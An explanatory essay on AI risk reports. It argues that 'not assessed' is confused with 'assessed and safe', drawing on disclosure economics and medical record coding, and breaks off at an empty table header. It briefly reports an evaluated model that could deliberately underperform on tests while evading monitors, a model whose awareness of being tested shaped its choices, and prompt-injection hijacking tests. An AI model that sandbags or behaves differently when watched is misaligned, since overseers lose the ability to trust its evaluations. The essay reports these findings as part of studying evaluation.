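# Telling "not assessed" apart from "assessed and found safe" in AI risk reporting

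## What AI risk reports contain and how a missing test comes to look like a safe result

An AI risk report states which dangers the developer of an AI model looked for, how it looked and what it found. Developers usually publish one when they release a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, lists "model card", "system card" and "safety card" among the names in use. The term "AI risk report" also covers reports that developers write under their safety frameworks, which are policies stating in advance what they will test for and how they will respond.

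The developer's own staff do most of the testing and writing, and outsiders contribute parts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran most of the tests itself for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, supplied a summary for the card of the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out on November 9. Its observations dated from September 23 and concerned an early snapshot of the model. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

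Regulators, customers, rival developers and researchers rely on these documents, mostly because they have few other sources of information. McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments and other outsiders need the evidence to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough. Some readers study the reporting itself. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares Anthropic's cards with those of OpenAI and Google, judging how transparent and checkable the cards are rather than the models themselves.

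### Tests, thresholds and safeguards

The evidence in a risk report comes largely from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as aiding a weapons project or a cyberattack. Some are scored sets of questions. Others measure how far people get when they work with the model.

Scores depend on elicitation, which is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, extra computing time or further training. A model that does badly on plain questions may do well with a search engine and further training. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try hard enough to elicit it, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that readers may not be able to tell which from the published report.

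A threshold is the level of capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. OpenAI judged in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security flaws and devise attacks on many strongly defended systems, all without human direction.

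Some of these thresholds are numeric. On its Transparency Hub, where it posts short summaries of its cards, Anthropic (2026) describes a test built from engineering problems that its staff had already solved. It expects a model able to substitute for its research staff to score 85%; Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%. The biology threshold is less precise. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an exercise from the Mythos 5.2 card in which 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, while no team's report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but complains that readers cannot tell what higher number would have changed the decision.

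Safeguards are the protections a developer puts around a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests or limits on who gets access. They make any test result harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products built on one underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access. A low biology score from Fable might only mean that the filters worked. It would be little evidence of what the model could do for someone who got past them, so Anthropic ran the catastrophic-risk tests of the 5.1 version on Mythos.

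Developers can also arrange their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) largely follows this structure. Its section on misalignment, the risk that a model acts in ways its developer did not intend, presents eight numbered claims, followed by limitations and an overall assessment.

### From model cards to system cards

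In the 2019 paper *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced the model card, a short standard document to accompany a trained model. McCaslin and colleagues describe model cards as the most widely adopted format for this kind of reporting, covering a model's basic details, its performance and other information that bears on risk. Developers later had far more to report about general-purpose language models. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* traces the resulting documents, including those for OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o, o-series and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude.

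Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, is 319 pages long. The September card for the 5.1 models has about 210 pages and covers seven areas. Roughly thirty pages deal with catastrophic risks under the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and roughly forty with ordinary skills such as coding and office work. The rest cover cyberattacks, responses to harmful requests, the model's behavior as an agent (carrying out tasks on a computer by itself), its alignment and its welfare. Mowshowitz's walkthrough of the 5.2 card shows the same main sections in nearly the same order.

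Cards also change after publication. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3 and added six dated entries to its change log by the end of that month. One corrected health-related scores after a misconfigured test. Another added an appendix on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A reader who wants to know whether a developer tested for a particular danger may have to search the right version of a very long document and then check that the short summary agrees with it.

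### One report with two gaps

Suppose an invented company, Northmoor, has a safety framework that names four risks: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, manipulation of the public, and sabotage by the model itself. Northmoor releases a model called Wren 3. In the risk report, the company describes a biology test and a cyber test, shows that both scores fell below their thresholds, and concludes, "Overall risk is low." The report doesn't mention manipulation or sabotage.

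Many readers will take that conclusion to cover all four risks, but whether it does depends on what happened inside Northmoor. The table lists four possible explanations for the missing manipulation result and three for the missing sabotage result. For each explanation, it shows what three different readers should do if they knew it was the true one. The customer is a bank that wants Wren 3 to answer its clients, and the rival developer is about to finish a model of similar strength.

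| What happened at Northmoor | Regulator | Bank | Rival developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation: staff ran a sound test, the score was low, and an editor cut the page for length | Ask for the page | Go ahead | Try the same test on its own model |
| Manipulation: the score reached the threshold and a manager dropped the page | Demand safeguards and investigate the omission | Keep Wren 3 away from clients for now | Expect its own model to reach the threshold and prepare |
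| Manipulation: staff used a test on which safe and dangerous models score alike | Require a better test | Begin with a small supervised trial | Build a different test |
| Manipulation: nobody ran a test before the launch date | Set a deadline for one | Treat the risk as unknown | Draw no conclusion from Wren 3 |
| Sabotage: staff ran a test and kept the result secret because it would help attackers | Read the result in confidence | Ask for a statement from an outside body that has seen it | Seek access through a confidential channel |
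| Sabotage: staff relied on their tests of Wren 2 | Ask what changed between the models | Check whether Wren 3 has tools that Wren 2 lacked | Avoid counting it as fresh evidence |
| Sabotage: staff judged that the risk could not arise, because Wren 3 only answers typed questions | Check the reason, and check again if Northmoor adds tools | Keep Wren 3 disconnected from its own systems | Disregard the judgement if its own model uses tools |

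A report may say "overall risk is low" but leave out a test result. An editor may have cut a good result, a manager may have hidden a bad one, or nobody may have run the test. The claim is true in the first case, false in the second and a guess in the third, but the report reads the same in all three. Regulators will delay harmless models if they always assume the worst, and will clear the model with the hidden bad result if they always assume the best. Developers can avoid leaving a gap in the report even when details are too sensitive to publish. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that they show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement in the report.

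Seven status labels distinguish these histories: *not assessed*; *assessed, below threshold*; *assessed, at or above threshold*; *assessed, inconclusive*; *assessed, result withheld*; *carried over*; and *not applicable*. Northmoor could have printed the right label beside each risk in a single line.

### Where the confusion enters

Northmoor's readers could at least notice the gaps, because the framework named four risks. If Northmoor had left manipulation and sabotage off that list, readers would have seen nothing missing. Anthropic treats the completeness of its own list as a claim it has to defend. The misalignment section of its August Risk Report includes the claim "Threat modeling is sufficient", where threat modelling means setting out how harm could come about.

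Readers can also mistake an empty cell or a missing bar for a safe result. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic charts how often attackers succeeded in hijacking various models through instructions hidden in emails, web pages and similar content. Lower rates are better, so a missing bar looks exactly like the best possible score, zero. The tests in which a model operates a computer through its screen did not include three rival models, Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. Anthropic guards against the misreading with half a sentence that names the three models and the missing test.

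Developers also run tests and publish only some of the results, or none. Anthropic's summaries on the Hub mention additional evaluations and refer readers to the full card for its "complete publicly reported evaluation results", which leaves open whether other results went unreported. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic reported that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model's internal activity suggested that it took the situation for a test and that this influenced a choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the company disclosed these results incompletely and gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how much to discount the audit's favourable results.

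A test can also disappear from one card to the next. OpenAI retired two of its older tests for hidden instructions before the Astra card. It named both and explained that recent models had saturated them, meaning scores had bunched near the top. If it had dropped them without comment, readers comparing the cards would have had to wonder whether Astra did badly on them.

Some reports base their conclusions about one model partly on another model's results. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 based its overall conclusion on the finding that the model did not advance the frontier beyond a more capable one. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 made a similar comparison with Fable 5. For the small model Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, Anthropic used only automated tests of biological and chemical ability, without the usual human experts and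 participants. It concluded that Haiku 5.5 falls short of CB-2 partly because stronger models do. This is reasonable up to a point, and Anthropic explains it openly, but a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at some tasks. On one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Someone who sees only "does not meet CB-2" would suppose that Haiku 5.5 had been tested in the same way as the larger models.

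Reporting a weak test as a pass is similarly misleading, and tests can be weak for reasons other than poor elicitation. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade the company's monitors, could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, so a low score might come from a model that was holding back. Anthropic handled a doubtful test more carefully in its card for Mythos 5.1. A version of the model without safeguards was tested on running covert influence campaigns and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets, Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive. That label seems fair, but it set aside a worrying score, and a test this weak can't rule out the danger either.

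That caveat appears in the card's executive summary but not in the shorter summaries of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on the Hub, which omit the test result. One passage there instead gives success rates for Mythos 5, the previous model. People who read only the short version don't learn that the newer model scored high or that Anthropic doubted the score. Developers can also add caveats late. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of limitations to state that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", so people who had already read or quoted the card had relied on a less complete warning.

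## Why readers cannot work out what silence means

A reader of Northmoor's report might infer that the missing manipulation result was probably bad, because the company would surely have printed a good one. Economists have studied this inference in theories of voluntary disclosure, in which a seller knows something about a product, cannot lie about it, and chooses whether to reveal it. The inference is sound when readers know that the seller has the facts, but readers of AI risk reports usually don't know whether the company has a result to reveal.

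### The unravelling argument

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. Buyers cannot look inside, but they know the seller has counted. The seller may print any true label, including a vague one, or leave the box blank. A seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more, so buyers who see a blank box conclude that it is empty. By the same reasoning, buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague. Paul Milgrom published a similar argument the same year, and economists call the process unravelling.

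The same thing happens with safety scores. Suppose a model's safety is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and everyone knows that the developer has measured it. If readers at first take silence to mean an average score, 0.5, every developer with a higher score publishes. The unpublished scores now average 0.25. Once readers realise this, developers with scores between 0.25 and 0.5 publish too, and the average halves again. This continues until readers take silence to mean zero. Smith proves the result for any continuous spread of values within fixed limits in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, notes for a Stanford course. Readers' estimate of an unpublished score can only settle at a value equal to the average of all scores at or below it. Above the minimum, that average is always lower than the value itself, so the estimate falls to the minimum.

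If AI reporting worked like this, nobody would need status labels. Readers would assume every missing result was the worst possible one, so developers would quickly publish any result that was better.

### When readers don't know whether anyone tested

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the firm earns. One explanation is that shareholders can't be sure the manager has a forecast, and a manager without one can't prove it. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, showed that managers with bad news can therefore stay silent, because investors can't tell them from managers who have no information.

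xAI put its readers in this position in July 2025, when it released Grok 4 without a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked the company whether a card existed and got no answer. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, then wrote on X that the company had run "dangerous capability evals", but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wondered publicly which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. Before Hendrycks's post, outsiders could not even tell whether there was a result to ask for.

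The safety example shows how much a developer can hide in such a case. Suppose now that each developer has run the test with probability p, and that readers know p but not which developers tested. Tested developers publish any score above some cutoff t and stay silent below it. That leaves two groups of silent developers:

- untested developers, a share 1 − p of the total, whose models average 0.5
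- tested developers with scores below t, a share p × t of the total, whose models average t/2

Readers who understand this give every silent developer the average of the combined group:

[(1 − p)/2 + p·t²/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p·t]

A developer scoring exactly t must do equally well by publishing, which earns it t, and by staying silent, which earns it this average. Setting the average equal to t and multiplying out gives

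p·t² = (1 − p)(1 − 2t)

Adding (1 − p)t² to both sides turns this into t² = (1 − p)(1 − t)². Taking square roots and solving for t gives the cutoff:

t = √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p))

Because all scores are equally likely, t is also the fraction of tested developers who hide their result.

| Chance that a developer tested (p) | Cutoff (t) | Silent developers, as a share of all | Those hiding a result, as a share of the silent |
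|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

The unravelling stops because the silent developers include some who haven't tested. These developers are average, so they raise what readers expect of any developer that stays silent. Even when 99 developers in 100 have tested, the worst 9% of those can still keep their scores to themselves.

The readers in this example know p, do the arithmetic correctly and get the right average for the silent group, but they are still wrong about both kinds of developer within it. At p = 0.5 they credit every silent developer with 0.41, but the untested models average 0.5 and the hidden scores average 0.21. Developers with something to hide therefore get twice the credit they deserve, while those who haven't tested get less than they deserve. A regulator also can't tell from the average whether to ask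 Northmoor for a test or for safeguards.

The last column of the table shows that silence becomes more suspicious as testing becomes more common. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) makes the general point that, for a fixed cutoff, silence is more likely to mean concealment when the sender is more likely to have information. This helps readers somewhat with biology tests, which large developers run routinely, but much less with manipulation or sabotage, where readers may have little idea what p is.

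Silence is also harder to interpret because developers run many tests. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reviews theories in which a sender holds an unknown amount of evidence, including one by Shin (2003) in which the sender may show any selection of good and bad signals. In all of these theories, unravelling fails if the sender can't prove that it has no more evidence. So when a developer publishes one biology result, readers still don't know whether it ran three other biology tests and left them out.

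### A duty to say only whether a test was run

Suppose a law makes every developer state truthfully whether it ran the test, but lets it keep the score private. Readers assign the average score, 0.5, to developers who write "not assessed". They know that every developer who writes "tested" has a score, so p = 1 for this group and the formula gives t = 0. Unravelling is then complete, and essentially every tested developer publishes its score, even though the law doesn't require it.

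This large benefit from one line of text depends on several assumptions. One is that the statement is true, and the law makes lying more tempting. At p = 0.9, a developer with a score of 0.1 gains 0.14 by staying silent without the law. Under the law, it would gain 0.4 by falsely writing "not assessed". An inspector therefore needs access to test records, or staff need a safe way to report a false statement.

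Stiffer penalties for nondisclosure can reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied a seller who must pay damages to buyers for hiding an estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages, or the chance of catching the seller, made the seller disclose less often. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) notes that some people describe this as an insurance effect, in which buyers who expect compensation pay a silent seller more because they have less to lose. A fine paid to the state would not compensate buyers, which is a reason to prefer fines to damages for encouraging disclosure.

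Full disclosure also depends on publishing being easy. Smith reviews older theory in which disclosure has a fixed cost, c. A developer whose safety score is at the cutoff, t, gets t − c by publishing and t/2 by staying silent, so t = 2c. If the work of checking a result and removing dangerous details makes c equal to 0.1 on the safety scale, the bottom fifth of developers stay silent even though everyone knows they tested. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) combines most of the classic theories in one framework with uncertain costs and likewise finds that disclosure falls as such frictions grow. The label *assessed, result withheld* at least lets readers see that a result exists.

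The example also assumes that a test is a perfect measurement. If a weak test counts as "tested", readers will learn little from its score. And the example treats p as fixed, although a reporting law could change how many developers test.

### How disclosure duties affect testing

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) concluded in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory, a result they called paradoxical. When sellers may hide results, buyers distrust silence, so sellers test to escape that distrust. If the law requires sellers to disclose whatever they find, silence can only mean that they found out nothing, so a seller can skip testing without being suspected of hiding bad results.

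A duty to report "not assessed" can have the same effect. In the safety example with p = 0.5 and no duty, an untested developer has a standing of 0.41. A developer that tests can publish a good score and hide a bad one, so its standing averages 0.59. Testing therefore raises a developer's average standing by 0.17. Once developers must say whether they tested, an untested developer's standing is 0.5. A tested developer gets its true score, which also averages 0.5, so testing no longer improves its standing on average and even a small testing cost would deter it. The label protects honest untested developers from the suspicion that had pushed them to test.

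How much this matters depends on what the tests are for. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguished information that only gives foreknowledge from information that can raise the value of the thing for sale. He found that voluntary disclosure gives too strong an incentive to acquire information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes a related result by Henry (2009), in which a sender whose research is hidden may do extra work only to offset the suspicion that it is selecting results. But a dangerous-capability evaluation can lead a developer to add safeguards, so there may be a loss if it is not run. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found that firms learn more about the risks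 of their products when disclosure is voluntary, and that society could be better off as a result. The difference between voluntary and mandatory disclosure disappears under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm its product does, however careful it was.

The effect of a "not assessed" label depends mostly on how readers respond to it. Suppose a regulator allows a launch only if a model's expected safety is at least 0.6. An untested model with an expected safety of 0.5 cannot be released, but testing gives it a 40% chance of release, so the developer has a strong reason to test. If the regulator lowers the bar to 0.4, the same model with the same label is certain to be released, and testing creates a 40% chance that it will be blocked, so the developer would rather not test. A duty to report "not assessed" should therefore come with a consequence for leaving a serious risk untested,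 such as a deadline for the test or limits on release until someone runs it.

### How people read silence in experiments

This theory assumes that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested that assumption with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate. If unravelling worked, receivers would guess 1 after silence, and senders would reveal every higher number.

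Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld. Jin and colleagues also asked the players about their beliefs. Senders were right on average about how receivers would act, and they adjusted how much they withheld to fit those expectations. Receivers' guesses also matched their own stated beliefs, which suggests that they misjudged the senders rather than guessed carelessly.

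The game should have been easy for receivers, because they knew that the sender had the number and could reveal it for free, and there was only one number to ask about. A bank reading Northmoor's report has none of these advantages. The overoptimism appeared when players did not get repeated feedback, and the bank will rarely get any, since nobody later reveals the missing manipulation score.

Even a minority of credulous readers weakens a duty to say only whether a test was run. Suppose everyone knows that the developer tested, but a quarter of readers still assume that an undisclosed result is average. If the developer cares about the average opinion of all its readers, the cutoff below which it stays silent rises from zero to 0.2. If half the readers are credulous, it rises to 0.33. This is a good reason to require a label that includes the outcome, such as *assessed, at or above threshold*,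 instead of just "tested", so that readers don't have to infer the outcome from silence.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. Smith cites studies in which firms cut information from contracts they had to file with regulators and managers refused to give figures on conference calls. But managers also volunteer a good deal of bad news, and Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020), whom Smith also cites, found that they do so more often than the standard theories can explain.

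*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that AI companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities, and noted that good evaluation results help sell a product. Companies could be hiding bad results, or they could have done little risk testing. The index measures only what companies publish, so researchers cannot use it to tell which explanation is right, and they face much the same problem as Northmoor's readers.

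### Where AI developers differ from the sellers in the theory

Grossman assumed a seller who would never deal with the same buyers again, to give the seller the strongest reason to hide things. AI developers face the same customers, regulators and critics at every release, and a reputation for candour may matter more to them than one flattering report. *Damages and Materiality* describes a theory by Schantl and Wagenhofer (2024) in which hiding bad news damages a seller's reputation, so the seller publishes good news and the very worst news but keeps quiet about what lies between. If AI developers behave this way, a missing result is more likely to be moderately bad than catastrophic, though that is a weak basis for approving a model.

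Readers also learn what to expect from repeated releases. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), which came out nine months after Grok 4, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, with methods and results for each. If xAI dropped one of these from its next card, readers would have far more reason to be suspicious than they had in July 2025. The omission could still have an innocent explanation, such as a test that had become too easy.

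Outside discoveries can later reveal that a company withheld information. Jung and Kwon consider a case in which investors learn bad news independently and managers then release information showing that things are not as bad as feared. The release reveals that the managers had been withholding that information. Northmoor would be in the same position if outside researchers found that Wren 3 could write effective propaganda and the company replied with a milder result from its own months-old test. A developer that expects such a discovery might publish early to avoid embarrassment. It might also wait, since the outside result may never come or may be less worrying than its own.

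The theories fit AI risk reporting worst on what counts as bad news. A seller of apples always wants buyers to believe there are more of them, but a high score on a cyberattack test is both alarming for safety and impressive as engineering. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, discusses that episode and analyses a laboratory with verified evidence of a danger. Publishing the evidence lets others defend themselves, but it also gives a rival reason to think the laboratory is ahead, and the rival may speed up. The most advanced laboratories lose most when rivals speed up, so in Ding's analysis they withhold warnings more often than the others.

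Paying laboratories to report doesn't straightforwardly fix this. Ding finds that, over a wide range of cases, a larger reward produces more warnings but also makes each one more likely to set off a race. Adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings can make a race much less likely. A reader who finds a cyber result missing therefore has to consider that the developer may have hidden a high score from its rivals or a low one from its customers.

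## Giving every risk a status: lessons from medical records

If a patient's record has nothing under "allergies", the patient may have none, or nobody may have asked. A doctor about to prescribe penicillin needs to know which. The organisations that set standards for medical records therefore give clinicians short codes to enter where information is missing.

### Codes for missing information

Health Level Seven International (HL7) maintains FHIR, a standard for exchanging medical records electronically. HL7's *DataAbsentReason* (2019) is a list of codes for recording why an expected value is missing. It still had 15 entries in November 2026, according to HL7's *ValueSet data-absent-reason*. The table gives eight of them, with an example of each.

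| Code | Example |
|---|---|
| `not-asked` | The clinic's routine never led anyone to ask how much the patient drinks |
| `asked-unknown` | A nurse asked about the last tetanus injection, and the patient didn't know |
| `asked-declined` | A nurse asked, and the patient refused to answer |
| `temp-unknown` | The laboratory has the blood sample and should report soon |
| `not-performed` | Nobody measured the patient's blood pressure |
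| `masked` | A result exists, but privacy rules keep it from this reader |
| `not-applicable` | The form asks a male patient for the date of his last period |
| `error` | The software failed and lost the reading |

HL7 groups the first four under a broader code, `unknown`. Relying on one broad code causes trouble. HL7's *CaBIG Flavors of Null* gives the example of a draft standard for cancer research data, whose field for sex or gender had a single code, "Unknown", that meant "unknown, not observed, not recorded, or refused". A researcher who finds that code can't tell whether to ask the patient again or respect a refusal.

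None of these codes means that a test came back negative. A laboratory that looks for bacteria and finds none has a result, and Solbrig's *Draft Recommendation for Item 2* says that clinicians should report it as one, as they should an indeterminate result. HL7's *FHIR 7150* describes two ways to distinguish a blood test's result from a missing one. A single field can hold "detected", "not detected", "inconclusive" or "test not done", or a separate field can hold the reason a result is missing. The seven status labels for AI risks use a single field, so readers have only one place to look.

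Lists need their own codes because an empty list may be correct. HL7's *List Empty Reasons* includes `nilknown`, for when a clinician has investigated to a reasonable extent and knows of nothing to list, and `notasked`, for when nobody has investigated. HL7 requires `nilknown` to be a positive statement by a clinician, never a default supplied by a computer. For allergies, `nilknown` means the patient or a guardian has said they know of none.

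HL7's *International Patient Summary Implementation Guide* has one code for "no information about allergies" and another for "no known allergies". A nurse who asked about drugs but not food can use a narrower code, "no known medication allergies". An AI developer needs the same precision if it tested whether its model helps with known biological weapons but did not test for novel ones.

Some systems in use still rely on blank entries to convey a status. Oracle's *Allergy Intolerance* describes a record system that has explicit codes for "no known allergies" but uses an empty response to mean "not asked", a convention that doctors using it have to know. HL7's *FHIR 11101* quotes advice against using an empty list to record "no known allergies", mainly so that software can find all allergy information in one place.

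Clinical trials have a stricter system, because the trial plan specifies which tests each patient should have. CDISC, a consortium that sets data standards for trials, provides a status field for marking a missed test NOT DONE and another field for the reason. The software company SAS lists one automatic check that flags any missing result not marked NOT DONE, and another that flags any record with both a result and a status. But CDISC's guide calls for a reason only "if collected", as a user called Cathy pointed out in 2013 on a forum for trial-data specialists, so a trial can report many NOT DONE entries without explaining any of them.

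### Cancer staging and the end of MX

Doctors use three letters to summarise how far a cancer has spread: T for the original tumour, N for the nearby lymph nodes and M for metastases (growths elsewhere in the body). The American Joint Committee on Cancer (AJCC) and the Union for International Cancer Control (UICC) jointly maintain the system. N0 means doctors found no spread to the nodes, N1 to N3 mean increasing spread, and NX means they could not assess the nodes.

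T works the same way. UICC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) gives the example of a patient with cancer in a lymph node of the neck. If doctors examine the mouth, pharynx and larynx and find no original tumour, they record T0. For a testicular tumour, they record TX if the testicle hasn't been removed, because they can't judge the tumour's extent until it has.

AJCC (2010) explains in the seventh edition of its staging manual that a case with TX or NX cannot receive an overall stage unless the patient has known distant metastases, which make it stage IV regardless of T and N. Under a rule like this, Northmoor could not have written "Overall risk is low" with two of its four risks unaccounted for. The rule also gives doctors a reason to avoid X, which both organisations want them to use as little as possible. UICC adds that X is not there to "simply fill in the blanks" when one member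 of the team lacks the data.

A zero also needs evidence. Doctors can write pN0, where p stands for "pathological", only if a pathologist has examined at least one lymph node under a microscope. If they relied on a physical examination and scans, they write cN0, where c stands for "clinical". UICC also recommends giving the number of nodes examined, because a finding based on 15 nodes is more reliable than one based on a single node. The code pN1b (3/15) means the pathologist found cancer in 3 of 15 nodes.

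The M (metastasis) category once had an X code as well, but AJCC and UICC dropped MX in their seventh editions. A doctor needs only a medical history and a physical examination to record cM0, so doctors hardly ever had a patient whose metastases they "could not assess". AJCC's *Stage* (2018) gives much the same reason for never using cMX. Pathologists had to put staging codes in their reports but often had no information about the rest of the patient's body, so their MX could simply mean that the patient's own doctor had the answer. The College of American Pathologists removed M from its report templates to discourage the use of MX.

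Doctors now record cM0 unless they have evidence of metastases, even if nobody has done a scan. UICC's *Essential TNM*, a simplified scheme, goes further and defines the negative code as "No mention of distant metastases". This default is tolerable in cancer care because a doctor has at least examined the patient. AJCC also doesn't allow pM0, a negative based on a biopsy, because a clean biopsy from one place can't rule out cancer everywhere else. AI developers have no routine examination that would catch manipulation or sabotage, so the same default would record both risks as safe for Northmoor even though it didn't mention them.

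Developers shouldn't copy the staging rule for doubtful findings either. If an ultrasound shows something in the liver that might be a metastasis, UICC tells doctors to choose the lower category, M0. A developer that followed this rule would report ambiguous results as safe.

### Pertinent negatives

Clinicians record pertinent negatives, which are findings they looked for and did not find, but which would have changed the diagnosis if present. For a patient with fever and a severe headache, a doctor writes "no neck stiffness" because stiffness would suggest meningitis. The doctor doesn't list absent findings that have no bearing on the diagnosis, such as a broken toe.

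A pertinent negative is more useful than "examination normal" because the next doctor can see which possibility the first one considered and what they checked. Northmoor's "Overall risk is low" includes neither. A developer's pertinent negatives should cover at least every risk in its own safety framework, because the developer has already said that a bad result on any of those risks would change what it does. A new model ability, such as running commands on a company's computers, can add risks to the list.

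### How medical records go wrong

Some hospitals save time through charting by exception, in which nurses record only what differs from a written description of normal. A blank then means "normal" if the nurse did the examination, but a nurse who skipped it leaves the same blank.

Electronic templates can put false statements where a record would otherwise be blank. A doctor can enter normal findings for a dozen parts of the body in one click and then change the entries for any that are abnormal. Unless the doctor also deletes the entries for parts that nobody examined, the note will record those parts as examined and normal.

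In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) compared doctors' notes with what the doctors did. Observers followed nine emergency doctors in training through 180 patient visits and made audio recordings. The recordings confirmed only 38.5% of the body systems that the doctors had recorded asking about. For physical examinations, the observers confirmed 53.2% of the recorded systems that they were able to check. The study was small, and the observers may have missed some quick examinations. The comparison also can't show whether the unconfirmed entries came from template text or faulty memory. Even so, a reader who trusted these notes would have believed that the doctors did many examinations that the observers did not see.

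Copying can carry an old finding into a new note. Wang, Khanna and Najafi (2017), in *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes*, traced the text of 23,630 notes by 460 clinicians at a California hospital. The clinicians had typed 18% of it by hand, copied 46% and imported the other 36%. Much of the copied text may have been correct, but pasting Monday's "lungs clear" into Thursday's note makes it look as though somebody listened to the lungs on Thursday. AI developers who draft each risk report from the previous one can also make an old finding look like a new one.

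A good code can also mislead if the person entering it doesn't know what the doctor did. Cancer registrars copy information from patients' charts into databases for researchers, but don't examine the patients themselves. Gress (2023), in *Blank Vs. X Definitions and Data Interpretation for AJCC Staging*, tells registrars to use X only if the treating doctor made no assessment or could not get a clear answer. If they can't find the information, they should leave the field blank. AJCC's *Critical Staging Clarifications* (2024) applies this to prostate cancer: a registrar enters cTX if the doctor did not do a rectal examination, and leaves the field blank if the chart doesn't show whether the doctor did one.

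Some registrars had been entering X whenever they couldn't find an answer. Doctors studying a national database saw cTX on records of breast cancer that had already spread. They worried that their colleagues had stopped examining the breast once they found metastases, and planned a journal article about it. Others saw similar codes for melanoma and rectal cancer and suspected that examinations and scans had not been done. When they asked AJCC to verify the findings, Gress told them that the registrars' coding was the more likely explanation.

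An earlier error came from a wrong definition of sentinel node biopsy, an operation in which a surgeon removes the first few lymph nodes that a cancer would reach. From 1998 to 2011, if the surgeon removed any other node as well, registrars recorded an axillary dissection, a much larger operation. In a 2011 analysis, 28–29% of patients appeared to have had the larger operation without the smaller one first, which looked like evidence of poor care. Doctors questioned the figure when it was presented at a national conference, and the database's managers later acknowledged that the instructions had been wrong, by which time they had 14 years of inaccurate data.

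Outsiders who study AI risk reports are in the same position as registrars. If Northmoor's report doesn't mention manipulation, a researcher should record "not stated" rather than "not assessed", because only someone who knows what Northmoor's staff did can say that they didn't assess it.

### The seven labels

The table defines the labels for one risk and one model.

| Label | What must be true | What readers may infer | What readers may not infer | Closest clinical code |
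|---|---|---|---|---|
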